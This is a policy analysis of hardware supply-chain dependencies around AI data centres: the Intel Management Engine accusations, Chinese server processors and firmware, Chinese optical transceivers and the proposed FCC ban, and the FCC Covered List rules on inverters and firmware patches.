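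Intel would have strong reasons to resist. Sales billed to customers in China made up 24% of its revenue in 2025. The US government became one of its largest shareholders that year, and Intel tells investors that this may expose its foreign business to extra regulation. The government has agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases, and its stake does not give it the power to rewrite firmware, but Chinese critics have a new reason to call the company an arm of the American state.

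### The accusations of October 2024

Some of those critics had spoken up before the US government bought its stake. On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the state, called for a security review of everything Intel sells in the country. Its main charge, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2024), was that the systems embedded in all Intel processors were vulnerable to backdoors created by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

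The association listed both well-known flaws and suspicions of espionage. China Daily's *Chinese cyber association calls for review of Intel products* names GhostRace, NativeBHI and Indirector, three weaknesses that researchers had made public that year. Pandaily's *Intel Responds to Accusations of “Cybersecurity Threat” Warned by Chinese Authorities* adds crashes in some desktop processors, the Management Engine, and IPMI, a standard for managing servers remotely.

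Some of the charges are stronger than others. The flaws and crashes were real, and Intel acknowledged in its annual report that it had to investigate the crashes and issue corrections. But such flaws are common in modern processors, and GhostRace also affected Intel's competitors. IPMI is an industry standard that servers with AMD processors also use.

The association has better grounds for criticising the Management Engine, because outsiders cannot fully inspect it. In 2017 researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turns most of it off, and Intel said it had added the setting for customers in a US government security programme. This suggests that American agencies thought the Management Engine was a risk to their own computers. It does not show that they had a way into other people's computers, and the association seems to have published no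 proof of an NSA backdoor.

Intel replied the next day that it had always put product safety and quality first and would discuss any concerns with the authorities. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) describes the threat as serious because the regulator had already used such reviews to put political pressure on Micron and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi. The association also complained in its article, on grounds more political than technical, that Intel earned nearly a quarter of its revenue in China while harming the country's interests.

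More than two years later, the regulator appears not to have opened a formal review of Intel. In August 2026 it opened one of Palo Alto Networks, based on the national security and cybersecurity laws, according to Xinhua. Firewalls are much easier to replace than the processors in several million servers, which may be why Intel has not faced a review so far.

### Hygon and Kunpeng

Two Chinese processor families have gained most from state purchasing, Sinolytics finds: Huawei's Kunpeng and Hygon's C86.

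Hygon began with AMD's first Zen processor design, which AMD licensed to a joint venture with Chinese partners in 2016. Hygon sold a modified version with Chinese encryption functions. The US government put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, and AMD supplied no later designs. Hygon has continued by itself, and *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a server processor with up to 128 cores.

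Hygon makes and sells the chips, so it presumably also issues their microcode and management firmware, mostly through server makers. AMD has no evident part in this and could not lawfully help much. The chips derive from an AMD design, however, and inherited some of its flaws. The Linux kernel treats Hygon's early processors, like AMD's from the same period, as vulnerable to Retbleed, a flaw that researchers published in 2022. Linux developers wrote a defence that protects both, but if a flaw needed new microcode, Hygon would have to write it without AMD.

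Kunpeng's supply chain is simpler. Huawei designs the processor and issues its firmware, using an instruction set licensed from Arm. Arm has no update channel to finished Kunpeng servers. It could refuse to license later versions of the instruction set, which would affect Huawei's future processors but not those already installed.

### Start-up and BMC firmware

Server makers usually license the base of their start-up firmware, or BIOS, from a specialist and adapt it to their own boards. The main foreign specialists are AMI and Phoenix of the United States and Insyde of Taiwan, and Chinese ones include Byosoft and Kunlun. Much of this firmware builds on an open-source project that Intel started. A server with an Intel or AMD processor also needs that company's proprietary code to set up the chip, so even a Chinese BIOS on such a server contains some US code.

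BMCs also combine products from several suppliers. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's BMC chips, though Huawei uses its own. The firmware may come from AMI, the open-source project OpenBMC, or the server maker. In each case, the server maker normally releases the finished update.

| Part | Who writes the fixes | How they reach a Chinese operator |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD microcode | Intel, AMD | Public download, Linux distribution or server maker |
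| Intel and AMD management firmware | Intel, AMD | Server maker |
| Hygon microcode and firmware | Hygon, apparently | Server maker |
| Kunpeng firmware | Huawei | Huawei or a partner that builds the server |
| Start-up firmware | The specialist, the server maker and the processor company | Server maker |
| BMC firmware | AMI, OpenBMC's developers or the server maker | Server maker |

If AMI had to stop supplying a Chinese server maker, the maker would usually keep the source code it had licensed, and it could fix many faults itself. It would lose AMI's later fixes and support for new processors. Switching to a Chinese firmware specialist is practical for the next server model, but few companies would rewrite the firmware of a five-year-old one.

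### Which processors stand beside Chinese accelerators

Nearly every server with Chinese accelerators runs Linux, and a Chinese organisation probably built the distribution used on new ones. Windows is rare on these servers, and CentOS is disappearing. BMC chips from Taiwan are probably common in servers that Huawei doesn't make. The processor is the hardest part to judge.

Huawei's recent systems generally use Kunpeng processors, although it sold an earlier Ascend training server with Intel processors. Sugon showed a system for 100,000 accelerators in July 2026. The system very probably uses Hygon processors, because Sugon is Hygon's largest shareholder and China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the system the first of its size produced in China. Cambricon, MetaX and Biren mainly sell accelerators that other firms put into servers, and Intel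 and AMD processors remain ordinary choices for those servers. Sinolytics says foreign brands still lead China's processor market as a whole.

One set of sales figures looks helpful but settles little. GMT8 Press' *Huakun Zhenyu* (2026) relays a count of 1,423,000 "non-IA" servers sold in China in 2025, up 24.3% in a market that grew 4.4%. The term seems to mean servers without x86 processors, which would include Kunpeng and leave out Hygon. More than 80% were general-purpose machines, so at most about 285,000 were AI servers. With eight accelerators each, those would have had room for

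285,000 × 8 = 2.28 million

accelerators, more than the 1.65 million that Chinese makers delivered that year. With two each, as in a small server for a shop or factory, they would have held 570,000, or about a third.

Huawei made roughly half of the Chinese accelerators delivered in 2025, and most of those probably run alongside its Kunpeng processors. Some of the rest are in Hygon servers. Perhaps a fifth to a half of all the Chinese accelerators delivered that year therefore run alongside an Intel or AMD processor, but this range is a guess, because no public source seems to match accelerators with the processors in the same server. Public tenders sometimes name the processor, and Reuters found several from 2024 in which Chinese state-linked agencies had ordered Intel Xeons for AI work. Private companies such as ByteDance, which buy far more servers, publish no tenders.

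## Chinese optical transceivers in US data centres

US data centres depend on China for some of the parts that connect and power their machines. Of these, Washington argued most about the optical transceiver in 2026. Chinese companies make most of the world's supply, and each module runs firmware. But the maker has no direct access to a module already in use, because the data centre's own staff install any update. The greater dependence is on the supply of new modules, because a cluster without enough of them cannot use all its accelerators. US officials have considered restrictions since at least 2025, but by early December 2026 they seem to have published no ban aimed at transceivers.

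### Two modules for every accelerator

A transceiver plugs into a port on a switch or on a server's network card and converts between electrical signals and light. Copper cables are cheaper, but at the speeds AI clusters need they work only over a few metres. Longer links use optical fibre with a transceiver at each end.

Nvidia's published design for the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster of H100 servers, gives an idea of the numbers. One version has 127 servers with eight accelerators each, or 1,016 in total. Two layers of switches connect them. About 1,020 cables run from the servers to the lower layer and 1,024 from the lower layer to the upper one, which makes 2,044. Every cable has two ends, but each of Nvidia's modules for this network serves two cables, so the cluster needs about

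2,044 × 2 / 2 = 2,044

modules, or two per accelerator. The storage and management networks need more.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need a third layer of switches, which adds roughly one cable per accelerator. On the same assumptions, it would use about 300,000 modules. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report, says some data centres need millions. That is plausible for a site with several hundred thousand accelerators, or for one whose modules each serve a single cable.

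### Updates through the switch

A modern transceiver contains a small controller whose firmware sets the laser's power, monitors the temperature and reports faults. Most fast transceivers also have a signal processor, a chip with its own firmware that cleans up the signal and corrects errors. The US companies Broadcom and Marvell are the main suppliers of these processors, so a Chinese transceiver often runs some American code.

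The module has no internet address and cannot fetch an update. Under the industry's common management standard, staff obtain a file from whoever sold them the module and copy it to the switch. The switch passes the file to the module over a slow connection separate from the main flow of data. The module typically stores the new version beside the old one, and staff then restart the module to run the new one. If something goes wrong, they can usually return to the old version. The link may drop during the restart, so updating the modules in batches is safer.

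The standard leaves the firmware file's format to the manufacturer, so how well a module checks a signature depends on the product. Nvidia and Cisco sell other companies' transceivers under their own brands, and their customers would normally get firmware from Nvidia or Cisco rather than from the manufacturer.

Many modules never receive an update after installation, so US operators would lose little if Beijing told Chinese makers to stop issuing firmware. An altered update would have to get past the operator's staff and perhaps an American reseller, while firmware installed at the factory would not. An operator worried about tampering therefore has more reason to examine new modules than to fear updates.

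### What a bad module could do

The simplest harm is disruption. A module can switch off its laser, weaken the signal or corrupt the data passing through it. In the SuperPOD design, a failed module in a server cuts two accelerators off from the cluster's main network, which is enough to interrupt a training run. Ordinary faults in network switches and cables interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run 35 times in 54 days.

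| Possible harm | What limits it |
|---|---|
| A link fails or slows down | Staff can replace a module in minutes, and traffic between switches can usually take another route |
| Data changes on the way | Network cards check for errors, which catches most accidental changes, and encryption with authentication catches deliberate ones |
| Someone copies the data | The module sees only its own links, has little memory and has no outside connection of its own |
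| The module interferes with the switch | It would need a flaw in the software through which the switch manages its modules |

These limits are weaker in clusters where operators leave traffic between accelerators unencrypted, as they often do to save time. A module there could in principle read the traffic. Telecoms companies already use slower plug-in modules that contain a small computer for monitoring traffic, so hidden functions in a transceiver are plausible. Getting the data out would still be hard. An 800-gigabit module carries up to 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, far more than it could store, and anything it sent would have to cross the operator's own network.

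Failures in many modules at once would be more serious, because operators usually respond to a failure by rerouting traffic and installing a spare, which requires most modules to be working. A hidden timer in the factory firmware could cause such failures without any outside signal. Operators can reduce the risk by buying from several makers, though two brands may share a signal processor or a factory.

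Nobody seems to have publicly documented a malicious optical transceiver. This is somewhat reassuring, since millions are in use, but few people check such a small part for hidden functions. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against widespread spying, which would produce traffic that someone might notice, than against code that has never been activated.

### Fifty-six per cent or two thirds

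The estimates of China's market share partly measure different things. According to the Korean news site iNews24's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (2026), the larger figure, from Counterpoint Research, is that Chinese firms shipped about two thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025. Counterpoint put their share of revenue from data communications transceivers at about 60%.

If the two Counterpoint figures covered the same products, Chinese firms would have earned 60% of the money from 67% of the units, and their rivals 40% from 33%. The average Chinese module would then have sold for

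(60 / 67) / (40 / 33) ≈ 0.74

of the price of the others, or about a quarter less. The comparison is rough because the shipment figure seems to include telecoms modules as well.

*FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives the 56% as China's share of the global market. It also refers to more than half of the world's manufacturing capacity, which is a different measure because a share of capacity would depend on where the factories are, while Counterpoint counts companies. All three figures are worldwide, and there seems to be no published count for US data centres alone.

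Zhongji Innolight is the largest supplier. Aaj TV's *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), also a Reuters report, cites Counterpoint's estimate that the company has 27% of the data-centre transceiver market, and says it earns 90% of its revenue outside China. Its best-known Chinese rival is Eoptolink. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites figures from the research firm LightCounting that put seven Chinese companies among the ten largest suppliers.

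Reuters says Innolight's and Eoptolink's customers include the biggest US cloud firms. Analysts usually name Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as Innolight's main American customers, and the same firms except Google as Eoptolink's. These lists are less certain than the market shares, because the makers' accounts generally don't name large customers.

### Chinese companies with Thai factories

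The Chinese transceiver makers Innolight and Eoptolink both have factories in Thailand, which lets them supply American customers without the US tariffs on Chinese goods. American companies, including Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics, have also made modules in China. A rule based on ownership would therefore cover different modules from one based on the place of manufacture.

| Module | Rule against Chinese-owned makers | Rule against goods made in China |
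|---|---|---|
| Innolight, made in China | Caught | Caught |
| Innolight, made in Thailand | Caught | Allowed |
| US company, made in China | Allowed | Caught |
| US company, made in Thailand | Allowed | Allowed |

Which rule makes sense depends on whether the danger is altered firmware or a loss of supply. Moving production to Thailand does little to reduce the firmware risk, because Beijing has legal authority over a Chinese parent company wherever its factories are, and the parent's engineers probably write the firmware for the Thai modules too. The move does more to protect supply, because a Chinese export ban would not automatically stop a Thai factory, although the factory may need parts from China.

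iNews24 reports that Chinese makers, in turn, produce few of the most advanced optical components and rely on foreign suppliers for some of them. Washington could restrict those components, as it restricted chip-design software in 2025, but the resulting shortage of modules would also affect American data centres.

### The measure that Commerce shelved

The Commerce Department was the first to work on a restriction, preparing a measure against sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres. It was part of a group of measures that would also have affected Chinese telecoms companies, routers and electric trucks. According to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026), Reuters reported on 12 February 2026 that the administration had shelved the measures ahead of President Trump's visit to Beijing.

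The full Reuters report, carried by The Standard, traces the delay to the October 2025 trade truce, in which China agreed to postpone export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Two unnamed sources said the department's leaders then told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The department replied that it was actively using its powers against such risks.

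Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it ironic that the government was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting it gain more in data centres. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, was not surprised by the pause, since Beijing had made clear that stable relations meant no new technology restrictions. China's control of the rare-earth supply chain had apparently helped to protect its position in the data-centre supply chain.

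### The ban that the FCC is drafting

On 4 August Reuters reported, citing four people, that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. The ban was meant to prevent Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year, but the sources stressed that the FCC could still change or drop it.

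There is reasonably good evidence that such a plan existed. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cites three industry officials who told POLITICO that the administration was considering adding transceivers to the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment judged an unacceptable national security risk. Three of Reuters's sources said the FCC would ban all new imported models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. That would avoid the problem of Thai factories, because an Innolight module would need an exemption wherever it came from.

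Stanciuc says Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the day after the report. Among American makers, Applied Optoelectronics rose 18%, Coherent 11% and Lumentum 7%.

In September several outlets reported that transceivers had escaped a different measure, which the FCC had adopted on 22 July. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) bars the agency from approving a new device that contains a digital component from a company on the Covered List if it would have refused a similar device made entirely by that company. The rule covers any part that uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 pulses a second, and transceivers easily meet this definition.

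*China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) connects the September news to this component rule. iNews24 relays a South China Morning Post report that the final text left transceivers out, but BTW Media lists them among the parts the rule can cover. The difference mostly depends on who made the module. A transceiver from Huawei, which is on the Covered List, could stop the FCC from approving the device that contains it. The Pentagon added Innolight to a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies in June, but that listing doesn't trigger the FCC's component rule.

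In July the FCC also decided against two broader bans for the time being, one on components from every company under a foreign adversary's control and one on software and firmware from listed companies. It said the comments it had received gave too little support for either, and that a firmware ban would be hard to enforce. The September reports were therefore right that this rule did not cover most Chinese transceivers, but the import ban that Reuters had described in August was still under discussion.

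### Microsoft's lobbying and the position in December

AsiaOne reported on 11 November that Microsoft and other companies had pressed the administration to drop the ban. Within weeks of the August report, Microsoft and a handful of other firms met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council. Microsoft declined to comment. One market research firm counted 35 Microsoft data centres under construction in the US and another 134 planned.

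The FCC may choose a much narrower ban. Morgan Stanley told clients in October that the administration was considering a restriction on Chinese modules that handle 3.2 terabits a second, and two of Reuters's sources confirmed that this threshold was under consideration. The fastest modules in wide use carry 0.8 or 1.6 terabits a second. Morgan Stanley does not expect production of 3.2-terabit modules to grow substantially until 2028, or data centres to install them widely until 2029.

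Such a ban would not affect current supply, and it would give American makers two years to build factories. Chinese modules would also remain in clusters built before it took effect, possibly into the 2030s.

A bipartisan bill from September would set a different limit by stopping the federal government from putting Chinese-made transceivers in its own sensitive systems. It would affect few commercial AI clusters directly, though a cloud company that serves government customers might prefer to buy one type of module for all its customers.

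As of early December, the FCC appears not to have published the import ban, and the bill appears not to have become law. The Commerce measure was still on hold in the last public reports. US data centres can therefore keep buying Innolight and Eoptolink modules, including new models.

### Arguments for acting early

Supporters of a ban base their case on what a component could do. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, named transceivers in their comments to the FCC and argued that such parts could allow remote access and data collection, with particular risks in data centres. Another commenter, Chris McGuire, pointed out that digital components run their own firmware beneath the device's operating system, where a compromise is harder to detect. The FCC agreed and added that hidden code could lie dormant for years.

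This reasoning fits a processor on a main board better than a transceiver, which a switch manages through a narrow connection. The incidents and studies the FCC cites for its component rule involve chips, modems and start-up firmware. One is a 2022 attack that erased satellite modems, but those modems, unlike a transceiver, were connected to an outside management network. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, found security consultants divided over how seriously to take the risk.

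A better argument for acting soon is that the transceivers get harder to remove with time. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy adviser in Washington, wants the supply chain secure from the start of the building boom. Officials who favour the ban want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American operators found slow and expensive to replace.

Transceivers are much easier to remove than phone masts. If replacing a module took five minutes, the 2,044 in the SuperPOD example would need about 170 hours of work, or a week for four people. The difficulty would be finding enough replacements, which depends on how much non-Chinese makers can produce. A government that wanted to be able to remove Chinese modules later could pay for that production now without banning anything.

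### The risk of idle accelerators

The industry objects that there are not enough other suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose report Reuters cites, found that Coherent and Lumentum make competing products but lack the scale to replace Chinese firms. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, said a ban could nearly halt construction, because accelerators that companies had already bought would sit unused until the companies had modules to connect them. The council had asked the FCC on 13 August not to add transceivers to its list.

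Independent analysts broadly share the concern. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, expects higher costs, delayed clusters and idle accelerators if the ban comes before Western factories are ready. Neil Shah of Counterpoint told clients that cloud companies would pay more and get less use from their accelerators. A lack of two modules costing perhaps $1,000 each could delay the use of an accelerator worth $30,000.

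Miller's warning seems too strong for the ban that Reuters described, which covers only new models. Companies could keep importing the models they use today, so accelerators already in the warehouse would not be left unused. The ban would affect later clusters, because each new generation of network equipment tends to need faster modules. The length of any delay would depend on how quickly American makers expanded, and a threshold of 3.2 terabits would give those makers the most time.

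Chinese makers have mostly avoided the security question in public. TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026) reports that Innolight said no relevant FCC document existed, Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, and TFC, which makes optical components, said it was assessing the effects. In these statements to investors, the companies neither admitted nor rebutted anything about the modules themselves.

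The Chinese embassy called the plans an abuse of state power in the name of national security. In August it said China would take "all necessary measures" if an American action caused material harm. Given what Beijing achieved with rare earths, US officials have to consider retaliation in other supply chains as well as the shortage of modules.

### Other parts in the Gladstone report

The most alarming account of Chinese-made parts in American AI facilities comes from Gladstone AI, a US company that advises on AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that Chinese manufacturers dominate the supply of several essential components and could use some of them for spying or sabotage. They say they interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited a large data centre with former special forces soldiers.

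Their main example is power equipment. They say the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors, and that such electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese transformers. They support the second claim with an article from the American broadcaster CBN, which is much weaker evidence than a published technical examination. They also say that generators, backup power supplies and copper cables depend on China.

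Harris and Harris give BMCs more space than any other part, but the supplier they worry about is Taiwan's ASPEED. They say it supplies 70% of the world's BMC chips, and they expect Chinese intelligence to target it. Their concern is reasonable because the chips are so widely used, but they present no evidence that China has compromised them.

Much of the report is hard to assess because Gladstone blacked out long passages, including most details of the attacks and some of the proposed defences. It often doesn't name its sources. One former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that only full control of the supply chain, from mining to installation, would guarantee safety. No country could meet that standard soon, and the two accept that a project would have to balance security against speed.

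TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* publicised a claim that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. The report TIME covered describes a physical strike on a key component. This would not require a Chinese-made part, but the owner might need replacements from China afterwards.

Harris and Harris predict that China will quietly delay shipments of generators, transformers and other components as competition over AI intensifies. Such withholding would involve no official order and would be difficult to prove. They acknowledge that buyers would probably blame high demand, which would often be the correct explanation during a building boom.

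## Chinese power equipment and US rules that can block its updates

Solar inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Unlike optical transceivers, they often have their own connection to their manufacturers. Factories in China make most of them, and US officials fear that someone could use these connections to disrupt the grid. In July 2026 the US government barred new foreign-made models of connected inverters from the US market. Existing rules would then have blocked security patches for inverters already in use, so the regulator suspended those rules the same day. Few of these measures were designed for data centres, and most data-centre power equipment seems to fall outside them.

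### A power device with a link to its maker

An inverter contains a controller whose firmware sets the voltage and controls how the device responds to disturbances on the grid. The maker or installer can usually connect to the inverter over the internet to check its output, diagnose faults and send new firmware. A large battery system has both an inverter and a battery management system, a controller that monitors the temperature and charge of the cells.

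Utilities typically put a firewall between their inverters and the internet to prevent direct communication with China, according to a May 2025 Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Households rarely take such precautions, so a home inverter may well accept its maker's updates automatically.

The same link can carry commands, so a maker that can switch an inverter off for maintenance can also do so for other reasons, without altering an update. Something like this seems to have happened in November 2024, when inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Deye had apparently meant to block units it had not approved for sale in those countries, and the incident led to a dispute with its American partner Sol-Ark. Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped. The motive seems to have been commercial, but the case is better evidence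 that a maker can disable inverters remotely than most of the warnings about sabotage are.

### The undocumented radios

The best-known claim in the Reuters report comes from two unnamed people. They said that US experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. One of them said that such devices, including cellular radios, had also been found over the previous nine months in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular radio connects through the mobile network, so it bypasses the utility's firewall.

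The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so it is unclear how common the problem was. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries.

The Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often failed to disclose and document what their products could do. A spokesman said that "this functionality may not have malicious intent", but that buyers needed to understand it fully. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the distortion and smearing of China's infrastructure achievements.

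pv magazine, a trade publication, said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the Reuters account. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and wanted more details and credible named sources.

The department's spokesman discussed undocumented functions instead of denying that they existed, which gives the story some support. The reply also points to an innocent explanation, that a manufacturer may fit the same circuit board in several models and leave a radio in products that don't need one. Nobody seems to have published a technical examination of the devices in the year and a half since. It is fairly likely that the experts found undocumented parts, but there is little public evidence that anyone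 put them there for spying or sabotage.

### From the grid to the data centre

Estimates of how much power an attacker would have to control come mostly from Europe. Experts told Reuters that 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption there, while an interviewee in a report by the German broadcaster DW put the figure at roughly 10. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese companies, estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. On these figures an attacker would need between

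3 / 200 = 1.5% and 10 / 200 = 5%

of it, at a time when the sun was shining. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

The American position is different, partly because Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, left the US market in 2019. Some US utilities have also tried to buy fewer Chinese inverters. But the United States has large solar farms and batteries that use other Chinese equipment, and they feed the grids that supply its data centres.

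If the grid fails, a data centre normally switches to batteries for a few minutes and then to generators, which can run as long as they have fuel. A short blackout caused through solar inverters would therefore do less harm to a well-equipped AI cluster than to the town around it. A cluster with little backup would stop until the power came back.

Data centres also contain their own inverters. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps a battery charged and uses an inverter to power the servers when the grid supply falters. Some sites add a larger battery to smooth out sudden changes in the cluster's power demand. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, mentions data centres among the users of battery backup but does not estimate how much of this equipment is Chinese.

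There seems to be no public count of Chinese power equipment in US data centres. The best-known UPS suppliers to those data centres are Vertiv, Eaton and Schneider Electric, none of them Chinese. Chinese companies are more likely to have made the battery cells, which contain no firmware. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for example, has installed Tesla's Megapack, a large battery, at its data centre in Memphis. Megapacks have often used Chinese cells, but Tesla supplies the software that controls them. A Chinese cell supplier can delay replacement cells but has no update channel to the battery. The risk from altered firmware depends on who made the controllers, which are the parts outsiders know least about.

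### A list that the FCC cannot extend by itself

The July 2026 restriction works through the Covered List, which the FCC publishes but can add to only on the basis of findings by national security authorities (FCC, 2026). A group of agencies convened by the White House sent its finding on inverters on 27 July, and the FCC added them to the list the next day.

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The requirement exists to control radio interference, and it covers even devices that emit radio energy only as a side effect. The FCC will not authorise equipment on the list, so new models cannot enter the market. Companies can usually keep importing and selling models it authorised earlier, and owners can keep using them.

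The FCC treats older entries on its list more strictly. In June 2026 it also banned further imports and marketing of certain previously authorised equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, though owners could keep what they had bought (FCC, 2026).

For its first few years the list named companies, starting in March 2021 with equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, and later adding Russia's Kaspersky and several Chinese telecoms operators. In December 2025 the government began listing whole classes of foreign-made goods, whoever made them. It started with drones and their critical components, then added consumer routers in March 2026 and inverters and advanced robots, such as humanoids, in July. The router entry hardly affects data centres because it covers devices intended mainly for homes. Mondaq's *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer-Grade Routers Added to Covered List* reports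 that FCC guidance excludes routers made exclusively for industry or large organisations.

These entries treat German-made inverters as foreign, just as they do Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says that the wording singles out no country but that most observers understand China to be the target. Makers can ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) or, for most classes, the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval. *Covered List Roundup*, a Wiley briefing from October 2026, says applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States.

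That condition suggests that the government wants factories as well as security. The passages the FCC (2026) quotes from the July finding refer to the lack of a secure American supply chain and to the inverters' ordinary remote connections, which foreign firms could use to turn the inverters off or collect data. The quoted passages do not mention hidden radios.

### What the August revision left out

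The July definition was very broad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Imports of Foreign-Made Power Inverters, Autonomous Robots Banned by FCC* describes it as covering connected devices that convert direct current to alternating current or the reverse. The government replaced it less than a month later, a change that Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026) calls a significant scaling back.

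The FCC (2026) published the new definition on 20 August. The list now covers an inverter only if it is designed to work in parallel with the public grid and has, or can accept, a part for remote communication or control. Both wireless and wired links, such as Ethernet, count, so the list includes equipment at large solar farms. The revision also removed inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. Inverters made in the United States mostly from American components are exempt too.

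The Department of War reasoned that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid can do only local damage, which its owner can generally manage. This makes sense for protecting the grid, but local damage at a data centre could mean losing a cluster worth billions of dollars, and the revision appears to leave out ordinary UPSs.

| Power equipment in a data centre | Does it run firmware? | Effect of the inverter entry since August 2026 |
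|---|---|---|
| UPS that cannot feed power to the grid | Yes | Apparently none |
| Foreign-made inverter for a battery that works in parallel with the grid | Yes | If it can be connected remotely, new models need an exemption |
| Battery cells | No | None |
| Battery management system sold separately | Yes | None |
| Power supply units in server racks | Usually | None, since they produce direct current |

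### How a security rule came to block patches

The FCC authorises a particular version of a device. Under its rules, any later change by the maker, including a firmware change, is a modification, but small modifications do not need a new authorisation. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes the two main kinds: Class I changes, which do not degrade the performance that the FCC certified, and Class II changes, which degrade it but still leave the device meeting the FCC's minimum standards. The maker has to submit test results for a Class II change. Most security patches are probably Class I changes, which generally require no filing.

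The FCC (2025) removed this option for listed equipment in October 2025, with effect from 26 December. At the time, the list consisted mainly of named companies that the government had distrusted for years, so the change made some sense. On 22 December the government added every foreign-made drone to the list. Their makers could no longer make even small changes under existing authorisations, and listed products could not get new ones, so the makers had no lawful way to patch drones that Americans already owned.

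The FCC's engineering office waived the rule for drones on 21 January 2026, after the rule had applied to them for 26 days. The office waived it for routers, and later for inverters, on the same day the government listed them.

| Class of foreign-made goods | Added to the list | First waiver | Original end date | Current end date, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
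| Consumer routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Inverters | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| Advanced robots | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

The first two waivers covered only Class I changes. In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) expanded them to include Class II software and firmware changes and moved both end dates to 2029. The office also promised to recommend that the full commission consider making the waivers permanent.

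The July notice, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), gave inverters and robots the wider version of the waiver from the first day. It covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" on devices the FCC had authorised before 28 July. The office interprets this phrase to include any update that keeps a device working, such as a patch for a security flaw or a change for a new operating system. An update that only added a new feature might not qualify. In August the FCC confirmed that the waiver uses the narrower definition of an inverter.

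The waivers do not cover the list's older entries for companies such as Huawei and Hikvision. These companies also need full certification for any change to any of their products. Hikvision may therefore be unable to lawfully patch security cameras that a data centre still has. In July the FCC asked for comments on allowing basic updates even for listed equipment, which might solve that problem.

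The waivers for whole classes also exclude hardware changes, which a maker may need when a component goes out of production. The FCC has handled such changes case by case. Because of shortages, it has since May allowed some changes to consumer routers for a year, and in October it granted the first such waiver for a robot.

### An unpatched flaw or an untrusted patch

US agencies found that foreign firms might use their connections to inverters to turn them off, but under the waivers the FCC allows the same firms to send new firmware to inverters already installed. An altered update would reach the inverters the same way as a genuine patch. FCC staff would probably not see it beforehand, because Class I changes generally involve no filing, and the tests for Class II changes cover the device's radio performance, not hidden functions.

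The case for accepting that risk is that unpatched flaws are a proven danger. In January 2024 the US Justice Department said that Chinese state hackers had taken over hundreds of small routers in the United States. Most were from the American brands Cisco and Netgear and no longer received security updates. In March 2025 the security firm Forescout reported 46 flaws in products from two Chinese inverter makers, Sungrow and Growatt, and a German one, SMA. It said that some could let an outsider take control of inverters. The makers issued fixes. If US law had blocked the fixes, inverters in the United States would have kept flaws that were already public.

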